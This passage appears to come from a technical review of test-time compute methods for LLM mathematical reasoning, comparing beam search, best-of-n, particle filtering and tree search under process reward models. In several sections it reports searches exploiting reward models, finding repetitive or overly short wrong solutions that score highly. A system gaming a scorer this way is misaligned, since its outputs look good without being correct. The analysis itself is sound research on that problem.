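In their MATH experiments with PaLM 2-S*, Snell and colleagues tried beam search with a fixed width of 4 and with a width equal to the square root of the budget. They added three-step lookahead to both settings and one-step lookahead to the square-root setting.

The width here is the number of continuations written for each partial solution the search keeps. With a budget of 256 candidates, a width of 4 keeps 64 at each step, and a width of 16, the square root of the budget, keeps 16. A fixed width of 4 always keeps a quarter of the candidates, while the square-root setting keeps a smaller fraction as the budget grows.

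Beam search outperformed best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues think the diminishing returns likely come from exploitation of the reward model. They show examples in which the search found solutions that end in repetitive steps with little information, and others that are only one or two steps long. Both kinds could plausibly get high scores, because a step that repeats something true adds no new error to penalize, and a short solution has fewer places where a mistake could appear. The paper doesn't count these cases, so we can't tell how much of the lost advantage they explain.

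Lookahead's weaker results may also be due to the extra computation it uses. Snell and colleagues count a lookahead search with N beams as N(k + 1) samples, because it generates k additional steps for every step it considers. With three steps of lookahead, a budget of 256 samples therefore allows only 64 beams. The chart compares that search with a plain beam search that has four times as many beams. While accuracy is still rising with the budget, lookahead could look worse in this comparison even if it slightly improved every decision.

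The paper offers two explanations for lookahead search's lower accuracy, its additional computation and its stronger exploitation of the reward model, but a comparison at equal compute can't separate them. That would require comparing searches with the same number of beams, such as a three-step lookahead search with a budget of 256 samples and a plain beam search with a budget of 64. If lookahead were still less accurate, the additional computation could not be the reason. If it were more accurate, lookahead would be improving the selection but using too much computation to do so.

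The compute estimate is also somewhat too high, because lookahead stops when the solution ends. In a ten-step solution, each of the last three steps has fewer than three steps after it, so a three-step lookahead generates 34 steps per beam instead of the 40 counted. In a five-step solution, it generates 14 instead of 20. The overestimate is proportionally largest for very short solutions, which Snell and colleagues describe as one symptom of exploitation.

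The way compute is counted doesn't explain why plain beam search lost its lead over best-of-N, since a budget of N lets either method generate roughly N solutions' worth of steps. If anything, counting generations favors beam search, because it leaves out the extra work of scoring every partial solution.

### Overtaken without falling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a similar crossover with fine-tuned versions of two open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They guided the search with either a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd or an outcome value model, which learns from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct one. They compared searches that kept between one and 32 paths, with eight candidates per path at each step, with the same number of independent solutions.

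With a single path, the search guided by the process reward model led independent sampling by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K. By 16 paths it had fallen behind. These are the approximate deficits at 32 paths:

| Search guided by | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 10 points | 20 points |
| Process reward model | 5 points | nearly 30 points |

These figures measure coverage, not the accuracy of a selected answer. Independent sampling overtook the search because the search's coverage rose more slowly, not because it fell. Coverage also makes independent sampling look better than it would in use, where a system usually has to pick one of its 32 solutions. The search has already filtered its paths, so a larger share of its finished solutions may be correct. Yu, Li and Wang note that coverage is the right measure where a program can check every answer, as in automatic theorem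 proving.

In another respect, the comparison favors search. A search that finishes 32 paths generates 256 candidates at each step, about eight times as much text as 32 independent solutions, yet it still fell behind.

In a second experiment, Yu, Li and Wang kept eight paths throughout and increased the number of candidates at each step. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. The search keeps one in eight candidates when there are 64, but only one in 32 when there are 256. The kept paths therefore come from a smaller share at the top of the ranking, where overrated steps matter most.

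To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang examined every step of searches that kept eight paths out of 64 candidates. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of four continuations on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, reached the correct answer. A failed search counted as a selection failure if at some step it produced valid candidates but kept none of them. Selection failures made up between 77% and 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the benchmark. The analysis covers only searches guided by the outcome value model.

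That range probably overstates the share of failures that the reward model causes on hard problems. Suppose each of the 64 candidates has the same 0.5% chance of leading to a correct answer. With 16 continuations each, about 8% of the candidates will count as valid by luck. The full pool will almost certainly include at least one of these, but the eight that the search keeps will include none about half the time. The analysis would count this as a selection failure, although no selection rule could have done better.

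Other evidence does count against the reward models, though. Yu, Li and Wang examined only the first selection. As they increased the number of candidates to 256, the chance of keeping a valid one rose slightly, levelled off or fell, although more problems had a valid candidate available. Luck in the labels could explain the levelling off but not the fall.

### A proposed limit on beam width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the largest number of candidates a search should consider at each step. It assumes that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whose true quality is D higher than the others'. It also assumes that the scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every candidate's quality.

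Among the n − 1 wrong candidates, the one with the highest score gains roughly s√(2 log(n − 1)) from noise. The correct candidate gains nothing on average, because it is a single draw. The two are level when this gain equals D, which gives the limit

n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²).

In these experiments, beam search with width k keeps k partial solutions and generates k continuations of each, so it selects from k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the limit on candidates, rounded down.

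| D/s | Limit on n | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

If the formula is right, a modest improvement in scoring allows many more candidates. Cutting the noise by 22% raises D/s from 2.33 to 3 and the limit from 16 candidates to 91. Both limits are low estimates, because the formula uses an approximation for large pools. The highest of 15 normal draws is on average only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and that average reaches 2.33 only with about 60 draws.

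Assuming exactly one correct candidate is a more serious problem. A larger pool then contains more wrong candidates but no more correct ones, so accuracy has to drop as the pool grows. The table shows how often the highest-scoring candidate is correct when D/s is 2.33. The last column changes only the assumption about how many candidates are correct.

| Pool size | One correct candidate | Random pick from the same pool | A quarter of candidates correct |
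|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 25% | 88% |
| 16 | 70% | 6% | 97% |
| 256 | 32% | 0.4% | 99.9% |

At the assumed limit of 16, the highest-scoring candidate is correct 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Selection never does worse than a random pick in this model, because the correct candidate is always more likely to score high. If the generator writes correct steps at a constant rate, as expected when it samples repeatedly from the same partial solution, accuracy rises as the pool grows. This agrees with the earlier result that light-tailed noise doesn't cause a fall when it is independent of quality.

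The formula therefore identifies where the best wrong score catches up with the average correct one, not where search starts to do harm. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single correct candidate is the hardest case, and that a beam of width k loses it only if at least k wrong candidates outscore it. They conclude that the true safe width may be larger than their limit, which is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that search beyond the limit degrades performance.

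Their experiments used 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark with ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd with a scorer based on perplexity, which is lower when the generator assigns its own text a higher probability. Text with lower perplexity got a higher score. The table shows accuracy in percent, and a width of 1 means one sample without selection.

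| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

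Search guided by the process reward model improved results for all three generators, and none showed a lasting decline by width 4. Mistral's results dipped at width 3 by less than the standard errors, then recovered. Testing wider beams would have taken a lot of compute, since width 4 took about a week on one A100 GPU for a single subject and random seed.

With perplexity, accuracy stayed level for Qwen and dropped for Llama and Mistral, by 5.4 and 3.9 points. Neither drop reaches twice its standard error if we treat the widths as independent measurements. Real drops are still plausible, because fluent text is easy to predict whether or not the reasoning is sound.

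Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s for either scorer. They inferred the limits, 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model, from the accuracy curves. The same curves therefore can't also test the formula, though Dalal and colleagues describe the results as a successful prediction. The experiment does show that the same generator and search algorithm can give opposite results with different scorers.

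They also looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly with one sample and wrongly with a width of 4, using perplexity. The wrong path consistently had the higher score. This reveals little on its own, because a search that selects for high scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right. One would also need the scores from questions where the wider search corrected a mistake.

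### Which generator and which reward model

The MR-BEN gains are over a single sample, which is an easy baseline to beat, so they don't show that beam search is the best use of the computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) tested the same combination of Llama 3.1 8B and a Math-Shepherd reward model on MATH-500, and step-by-step search did worse than a simple majority vote.

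They compared best-of-n with search methods at budgets of 4 to 256, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators and process reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Best-of-n usually did better with Math-Shepherd and two reward models from the RLHFlow project. Search did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models, and its results kept improving substantially as the budget grew.

Liu, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each reward model judges solutions from an unfamiliar generator. Best-of-n uses the reward model only to pick the final answer, but a search uses it at every step, so early misjudgments can confine the search to poor solutions. This fits their finding that search and sampling methods work better with reward models that are better at finding mistakes in individual steps. But the reward models also differ in their base models and training data,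 so the comparison doesn't isolate unfamiliarity as the cause.

In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, search did better than best-of-n with small generators and worse with large ones. A large generator needs less guidance at each step. If it takes the right step 98% of the time, it solves a ten-step problem 82% of the time with one sample, and at least one of four samples is correct 99.9% of the time. Search then adds little and can still discard a correct path.

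Results from a very small generator were similar. In 2024, Beeching, Tunstall and Rush tested Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500 for Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*. Beam search with a budget of 4 was as accurate as best-of-16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-256. Beam search was more accurate over the whole benchmark, but it tended to do worse than best-of-n on easier problems, especially at large budgets.

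Liu, Gao and colleagues also found that searches with equal nominal budgets can generate very different numbers of tokens. With the same generator and nominal budget, search with one of the two RLHFlow reward models produced nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other. The reward models' training solutions averaged 333 and 237 tokens, and the model trained on longer solutions led to longer outputs. In one example, the one trained on shorter solutions gave high scores to short responses and steered the search to a wrong answer. This resembles the very short solutions found with PaLM 2 and suggests that a length preference can come from the training data.

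### Keeping the search from collapsing

Beeching, Tunstall and Rush examined their search trees and found that a single high-scoring step could dominate the search. Beam search ranks all candidates together, so the continuations of one step can fill the entire beam. A budget of 256 then produces many variations on one idea, all of which are wrong if the idea is wrong.

*Diverse verifier tree search* is designed to keep one overrated step from taking over the whole search. It divides a budget of N into N/M separate trees, where M is the beam width. In each tree, the generator writes M candidates for the next step and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one. With N = 16 and M = 4, there are four trees, and each chooses among four candidates at every step. Candidates in different trees never compete, so an overrated step can ruin only its own tree. On Llama 3.2 1B, beam search was still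 better at small budgets, but the diverse search was better at large ones.

Each tree is a single-path search like the one calculated earlier, which succeeded 59% of the time with a 5% loss per step. Four such trees would contain a correct solution 97% of the time if their failures were independent, compared with 84% for 16 complete samples using the same compute. In practice the failures will overlap, because every tree uses the same reward model. If that model always overrates a certain mistake, the search may make that mistake in most of the trees. Diverse search limits how far one bad decision spreads, but selection within each tree is just as strong.

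Particle filtering selects less strictly than beam search, which always drops the lowest-scoring partial solutions. In *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025), the generator adds one step to each of N partial solutions, called particles, and the reward model scores them. The method then draws N particles at random, with replacement, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. A particle can be drawn several times or not at all, and even the lowest-scoring ones sometimes survive.

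Puri and colleagues draw each particle with probability proportional to e raised to its score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring particle is at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scoring one. They report that in tests of small Llama and Qwen models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster as the budget grew than it did with deterministic search.

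Random drawing can also lose a correct path. With 16 equally weighted particles, each has a 36% chance of not being drawn in a given round. This matters most when only one particle is correct, because several correct particles are unlikely to disappear together.

Standard particle filtering can also commit too early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that when the process reward model is imperfect, very uneven weights reduce the variety of particles until the method behaves like a greedy search. The paper's modified version, which tries to preserve variety and look ahead, did better at every number of particles tested.

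Yu, Li and Wang provide some separate evidence for random selection. For the selection stages of their DeepSeekMath searches, they drew the paths to keep at random, again favoring higher scores. This raised the probability of keeping a valid path by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.8 to 6.1 points on MATH. The biggest gain on MATH came from the setting closest to ignoring the scores. They tested only individual selections, not whole searches.

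### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can return to a path it had set aside. It keeps a tree of all the partial solutions it has generated, with an average score for each. In each cycle, it moves down the tree to a promising or little-explored partial solution, adds new steps there, and has the generator finish the solution. The finished solution's score then updates the averages along the path. If a sound first step scores poorly early on, its average can therefore still rise if the search tries it again and finds good solutions.

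*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tests whether this flexibility improves results, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, score at the last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Single-path search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
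| Beam search, 4 paths, cumulative scores | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Monte Carlo tree search used about 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8 without a significant gain in accuracy. One multiple-choice set, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%, pulls down its average. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, which is still a very small gain for the extra tokens. The study tested best-of-n only with eight samples, so its results don't show how the comparison would change with a larger pool.

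Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores that the reward model gives to unfinished solutions. The correlation between a score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Search depends on those early scores, while best-of-n can ignore them. Part of the difference in correlation is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success predicts the outcome less well when the generator still has ten steps in which to make a mistake. The lower correlation shows that early decisions are riskier, but it doesn't by itself show that the reward model scores early steps badly.

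Tree search can also fail because it runs out of tokens. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B on one of the hardest MATH-500 problems, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. Standard Monte Carlo tree search kept adding alternatives to the early steps until late in the run and never reached a correct answer. A version that concentrates on a few promising paths as the remaining tokens decrease found one. This is a single example, but this kind of failure could occur even if every score were accurate.

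## Problem difficulty and unfamiliar problems

Two common measures of a problem's difficulty are the generator's success rate, which is the share of its single answers that are correct, and a label that comes with the dataset, such as MATH's levels from 1 to 5. The two measures can differ because a problem that people find hard may be easy for a particular model.

To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 solutions from PaLM 2-S* for each of their 500 MATH problems, ranked the problems by the share of correct solutions, and divided them into five bins of about 100 problems each. These bins predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's own difficulty levels did.

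Difficulty bins of equal size work less well for strong generators. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a success rate above 80% on 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems. If the problems were split into five equal bins, three bins and most of a fourth would lie above 80%, so the model would solve even a "medium" problem more than 80% of the time. They instead use fixed thresholds: a problem is easy if the success rate is above 50%, medium if it is between 10% and 50%, and hard if it is below 10%.

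### Beam search in the five bins

Snell and colleagues compared beam search of width 4 against weighted voting over independent solutions, at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Bin | Result as the budget grew |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search became less accurate, weighted voting did not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search stayed ahead of weighted voting |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

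In the 2025 version of their paper, Snell and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other generators, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-M, and saw broadly similar patterns. That makes chance a less likely explanation, although a bin of 100 problems is small.

The paper attributes search's gains in the harder bins to the generator's low success rate. Independent samples rarely contain a correct solution, so steering the generator towards one can help a lot. Its explanation for the easier problems is that the reward model's judgments are probably mostly correct already, so further selection mainly amplifies whatever irrelevant features the reward model has learned to reward.

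This explains why search has little room to improve results on easy problems, but it doesn't fully explain why a bigger budget makes them worse, because with a fixed width of 4, each selection is equally strict at every budget. One possible reason is that a larger search is more likely to find a rare overrated step, whose continuations can then displace the other candidates.

Suppose 1 in 256 sampled first steps contains a mistake but scores higher than any correct step, and its continuations score just as highly. A search with a budget of 4 has a 1.6% chance of generating such a step, while a search with a budget of 256 has a 63% chance. If the larger search generates it once and keeps 64 candidates per round, extending each in four ways, the mistake appears in 4 candidates in the next round, then 16, then 64. By the fourth selection, every candidate the search keeps contains the mistake.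 Among 256 independent solutions, the same mistake would appear about once and contribute a single vote.

Voting may therefore be part of the reason that accuracy did not fall with independent samples. Snell and colleagues also tried returning the single highest-scoring solution, without sorting the problems by difficulty. This remained competitive with weighted voting when they used the process reward model, but accuracy fell at high budgets when they used the outcome reward model.

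*Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found a related pattern when it compared the highest-scoring of 32 samples per question with a simple majority vote. The highest-scoring answer was correct less often than the vote on easy questions and more often on hard ones. Monte Carlo tree search guided by a reward model improved on best-of-n but still did worse than majority voting on the two easiest levels. When most samples reach the right answer, the vote is almost always right, so a reward model can only match it or do worse. When the right answer is in the minority, the vote usually fails, and even an unreliable reward model may help. These comparisons used a fixed number of samples, so they don't show that accuracy fell as n grew.

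### Choosing a method by difficulty

Snell and colleagues used the bins to choose a method for each problem. For each bin and budget, they found whether beam search or weighted voting did better on half of the problems, used that method on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They call this policy compute-optimal. At low budgets, it nearly matched weighted voting that used up to four times as much computation. For example, the policy with 16 generations nearly matched weighted voting with 64.

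Sorting problems by success rate requires knowing which solutions are correct, and a deployed system doesn't have that information. Snell and colleagues therefore also built bins from the reward model's average score over the same 2,048 solutions. At low budgets, the policy saved about as much with these predicted bins as with the true ones. At higher budgets, it lost some of the benefit with the predicted bins but not with the true ones.

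The saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty. Drawing 2,048 solutions to avoid 48 generations makes no sense for a single question, and a system that already had 2,048 solutions could vote among them. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reusing the same samples for the search, or training a model to predict difficulty directly from the question, but they tested neither. The fourfold figure is best read as the most that knowing the difficulty could save in this setup.

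A smaller sample would be enough to separate very easy problems from the rest, but it would not reliably separate hard problems from ones the generator can't solve. Even with an answer key, a generator with a 2% success rate has a 72% chance of producing no correct solution in 16 attempts. Average scores also make a problem look easier than it is when the reward model overrates wrong answers to it.

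The best method for a given difficulty also depends on the generator. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that, with generators smaller than 7 billion parameters, best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, as with PaLM 2. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, diverse verifier tree search did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search worked better on hard ones. With 72 billion parameters, best-of-n was best at every difficulty. A policy tuned on one generator may therefore work poorly for another, even when both have the same success rate on a problem.

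### Coverage by MATH level

Yu, Li and Wang used the MATH levels and seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that search does the most damage on hard problems. The table shows the coverage of their searches minus that of the same number of independent samples, in percentage points. The generator is DeepSeekMath 7B. For the last two columns, they left the tested level out of the training data.

| Search guided by | Paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
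|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

With the outcome value model and 32 paths, the deficit grows with each difficulty level, from 3.1 points to 23.9. With the process reward model, the deficit is larger than the outcome value model's at every level, but it peaks at level 4 and shrinks at level 5. Yu, Li and Wang describe both trends as approximately steady, which overstates how steady the process reward model's trend is. They also report that the Math-Shepherd training data is noisy and lacks labels for some steps, and they suspect that this hurt the process reward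 model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about process reward models in general.

Search is more likely to lose a correct solution when few partial solutions lead to one. If half of the candidates at some step are valid, eight chosen at random will include at least one valid candidate over 99% of the time. If only 2% are valid, the eight will include none about 85% of the time. Yu, Li and Wang found that failed selections were concentrated at steps with few valid candidates. But random selection would produce the same pattern, so their finding doesn't show that the reward model ranks candidates less accurately on hard problems.

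Leaving a difficulty level out of training made search worse relative to independent sampling. At 32 paths, search's deficit with the outcome value model grew by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 points on level 5. With the process reward model, it grew by 2.3 and 1.3 points. The generator's training data also lacked that level, and the reward models started from the generator, so both may have performed worse on the unfamiliar problems. Selection failures made up 84% of failed searches on unfamiliar level 4 problems and 81% on level 5, compared with 80% for the same generator on MATH as a whole. These shares are too similar to attribute the extra deficit to the reward model alone.

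Another result more strongly suggests that the scores were less useful on unfamiliar problems. When Yu, Li and Wang drew the surviving paths partly at random instead of keeping the top eight, the chance of keeping a valid path rose by 8.7 to 11.8 points on the unfamiliar level 4 problems and by 5.3 to 11.2 points on level 5, compared with at most 6.1 points on ordinary MATH.

Liu, Gao and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they moved from MATH-500 to the harder AIME 2024 problems. Coverage rose a lot with the budget, but the accuracy of the selected answers improved only moderately. They concluded that process reward models also generalize poorly to new tasks, especially harder ones.

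### Why the two studies are compatible

Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the returned answer, and their finding about easy problems comes from comparing beam search with its own results at smaller budgets. Yu, Li and Wang compared the coverage of a search with the coverage of unfiltered samples.

A search can have lower coverage than independent sampling, meaning it is less likely to produce at least one correct solution, and still return the right answer more often. Suppose the generator solves a hard problem 5% of the time. Among 32 independent solutions, at least one is correct 81% of the time, but on average only 1.6 are correct, so the reward model has to pick out one or two correct solutions from about 30 wrong ones. Now suppose a search finds a correct path half the time, and nearly all of its 32 solutions are correct when it does. Its coverage is 31 points lower, but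 it returns the right answer about half the time, because almost any solution the reward model picks is correct when the search has found a correct path.

The two measures are the same when there is only one finished solution, so the studies can be compared directly on the single-path rows of the table, where they mostly agree. Search helped most at levels 2 to 4 and much less at level 5, similar to the result for PaLM 2. The easiest level is a partial exception because search still added 8.5 to 11.6 points there, but a single path is also the smallest possible search.

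### How difficulty moves the turnover point

In the earlier three-class example, 40% of answers were correct and one in 1,000 was fooling. A harder problem has fewer correct answers and may have more fooling ones. The table applies the same formula to a problem where 2% of answers are correct, first with fooling answers still at one in 1,000 and then at 2%.

| n | 40% correct, 0.1% fooling | 2% correct, 0.1% fooling | 2% correct, 2% fooling |
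|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 21% | 17% |
| 34 | 97% | 48% | 25% |
| 150 | 86% | 82% | 5% |
| 400 | 67% | 67% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% | under 0.1% |

If only the correct answers become rarer, the peak moves from 12 samples to about 150 and drops from 98.6% to 82%. Many pools still lack a correct answer at larger sample counts, so extra samples keep improving accuracy for longer. By 400 samples, almost every pool contains a correct answer, and accuracy is the same on easy and hard problems. If fooling answers are as common as correct ones, accuracy peaks at only 25%, at about 34 samples. From 193 samples onwards, best-of-n does worse than a single sample.

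Difficulty can therefore delay the turnover or bring it forward, depending on how quickly fooling answers become more common as problems get harder. If one wrong answer in 600 is fooling on both problems, the fooling share rises from 0.1% to 0.16% because the harder problem produces more wrong answers. Accuracy then peaks at 75%, at about 128 samples. The increase in fooling answers could be much larger if the mistakes on hard problems are subtler. A wrong answer also needs only to outscore the best correct answer in the pool, which is easier when the pool contains one correct answer instead of 50.

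*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that wrong answers with overly high scores matter more on hard problems. It used reasoning models as judges and measured a problem's difficulty by the share of candidate answers that were correct. Scoring individual steps as well as the whole answer helped filter out wrong answers that the judge had accepted, and this helped more on difficult problems.

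A reward model that answers only yes or no shows the effect of scarcity on its own. Let p be the generator's success rate, α the chance that the reward model accepts a wrong answer, and β the chance that it rejects a correct one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes best-of-n with such a model. With enough samples the pool always contains an accepted answer, and the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

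p(1 − β)/[(1 − p)α + p(1 − β)].

If the reward model never rejects a correct answer and accepts 1% of wrong ones, accuracy levels off at 98.5% when 40% of sampled answers are correct, at 67% when 2% are, and at 9% when 0.1% are. The reward model makes mistakes at the same rate in all three cases. Accuracy levels off instead of falling because an accepted wrong answer gets the same score as a correct one.

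The paper concludes that drawing more samples fully makes up for correct answers that the reward model rejects. By the paper's formula, this is true only if the reward model never accepts a wrong answer. If 2% of samples are correct (p) and the reward model accepts 1% of wrong answers (α), raising the share of correct answers it rejects (β) from 0 to 50% lowers the limit on accuracy from 67% to 51%, however many samples one draws.

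On the hardest problems, over-optimization may not reduce accuracy, because accuracy starts near zero and stays there if a prompt has practically no good responses. But *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues that the chance of accepting a bad response as good rises with n on such prompts. If each bad response has a 1% chance of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one is about 10% at n = 10 and 63% at n = 100. A system meant to report failure when no response is good enough would do so less often as n increases.

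### Equally hard problems with opposite curves

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies the curve for a single problem. In its analysis, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

The contest is simplest with two samples. If w is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, the second sample changes accuracy by

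p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

Accuracy rises if w is above one half and falls if it is below. In the Jeff and Brad pool, the correct answers won four of the six possible comparisons, and accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.5. At very large n, the result depends instead on whether the highest-scoring answers are mostly correct or mostly wrong. Together, these two conditions give four kinds of problem.

| From n = 1 to n = 2 | At very large n | Typical curve |
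|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 100% | Steady improvement |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 100% | A fall, then a rise |
| Accuracy rises | Approaches 0% | A rise, then a fall |
| Accuracy falls | Approaches 0% | Steady decline |

If the generator's success rate on a problem is above 0% and below 100%, the rate doesn't determine whether either condition holds. Two problems that the generator solves equally often can therefore have opposite curves, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a turnover exists. Difficulty does affect how high accuracy can get and when it gets there.

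Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises and later falls as n grows. An answer is most likely to be correct if it scores 3.6. If half of the generator's answers are correct, an answer with that score has an 88% chance of being correct. If 2% are correct, the chance is 13%, so best-of-n can't exceed 13% accuracy at any n.

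Yano and colleagues also derive a crossover at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one. With means μ and standard deviations σ for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers, it is

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

which is about 3,000 here. The formula leaves out the success rate. That does little harm when half the answers are correct, but with a 2% success rate, a pool of 1,000 pits the best of about 20 correct answers against the best of 980 wrong ones, and the wrong answers are ahead from the start. Yano and colleagues caution that the crossover is not the exact peak. The difference can be large, because with half the answers correct, accuracy in this example peaks at roughly 20 to 30 samples.

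They report that tests on synthetic data and real reward-model scores are consistent with the theory. There is still much less evidence about individual problems than about whole benchmarks, because most published curves are benchmark averages.

### What an average can hide

At high budgets, beam search and weighted voting had similar overall accuracy with PaLM 2. Beam search was falling behind on the easy problems and gaining on the harder ones, but this was visible only when the problems were binned by difficulty.

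The same thing can happen with a single method. Suppose a benchmark is half easy problems, from the first column of the three-class table, and half hard problems, from the second. Average accuracy rises from 60% at n = 12 to a peak of 85% at about n = 117, while accuracy on the easy half falls from 98.6% to 89%. Someone who saw only the average would miss this decline.

Average accuracy can also make the best n look small when it is large. Suppose that on half of a benchmark's problems, 40% of sampled answers are correct and 2% fool the reward model, while on the other half, 0.5% are correct and one in 100,000 fools it. Average accuracy peaks at 44% with seven samples, drops to 26% at around 90, and then climbs to 49% at about 1,240. An experiment that stopped at 64 samples would show the first peak and the decline after it, but not the higher peak.

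The curve for a single problem is very noisy at large n. Averaging over groups of problems reduces the noise, but the groups should reflect how the reward model behaves as well as how often the generator succeeds. The two-sample test is a practical way to do this. With 16 correct and 16 wrong answers, it estimates w from the 256 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. It can't detect a rare wrong answer that fools the reward model and would matter only at large n.

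## Selection rules that delay or prevent the fall

Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score, so it can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was before selection. This helps when the answer is correct and hurts when it is a wrong answer that scores highly. The rules in this section all give less weight to the top of the ranking.

A selection rule can be good because it keeps accuracy from dropping far as n grows, or because it reaches a higher peak than best-of-n. Picking a candidate at random does the first, but is no more accurate on average than drawing a single sample. Many comparisons test a new rule against best-of-n at a very large n, where best-of-n may be well past its peak, so a win there doesn't show that the new rule has a higher peak.

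### Voting among the top answers

Cobbe and colleagues improved on best-of-n by ranking the solutions with the verifier and taking a majority vote among the top few. Counting only the top solution gives best-of-n, and counting all n gives an ordinary majority vote. Counting more solutions makes the result depend less on the very top of the ranking.

In the three-class example, with 40% of answers correct and 0.1% fooling, a pool of 1,000 contains one fooling answer on average. Best-of-n picks a correct answer 37% of the time. A vote among the five highest-scoring answers returns the correct answer unless at least three of them are fooling answers that agree, so its accuracy is at least 92%.

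Larger pools can support more voters, but too many voters for the pool's size can make the result worse. When only 2% of answers are correct, a pool of 100 has about two correct ones, and a vote among the top 30 sets them against about 28 wrong ones. The vote fails if three of the wrong ones share a final answer. A pool of 1,000 has about 20 correct answers, nearly all of them in the top 30, so a vote among the top 30 does well.

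Voting works when correct solutions agree with each other more than wrong ones do. A misreading of the question shared by many solutions can break this condition. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct, 40% make the same mistake, and the rest are scattered. A simple majority vote is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 11% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000. Weighted voting helps only if the scores separate the two groups well enough. If the correct solutions score 0.6 on average and the common mistake scores 0.5, weighted voting still picks the mistake in a large pool, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 is more than 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

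So performance can fall with voting too. Voting protects against rare answers with very high scores, but not against common mistakes with ordinary scores. It takes almost no compute to run.

### Several reward models instead of one

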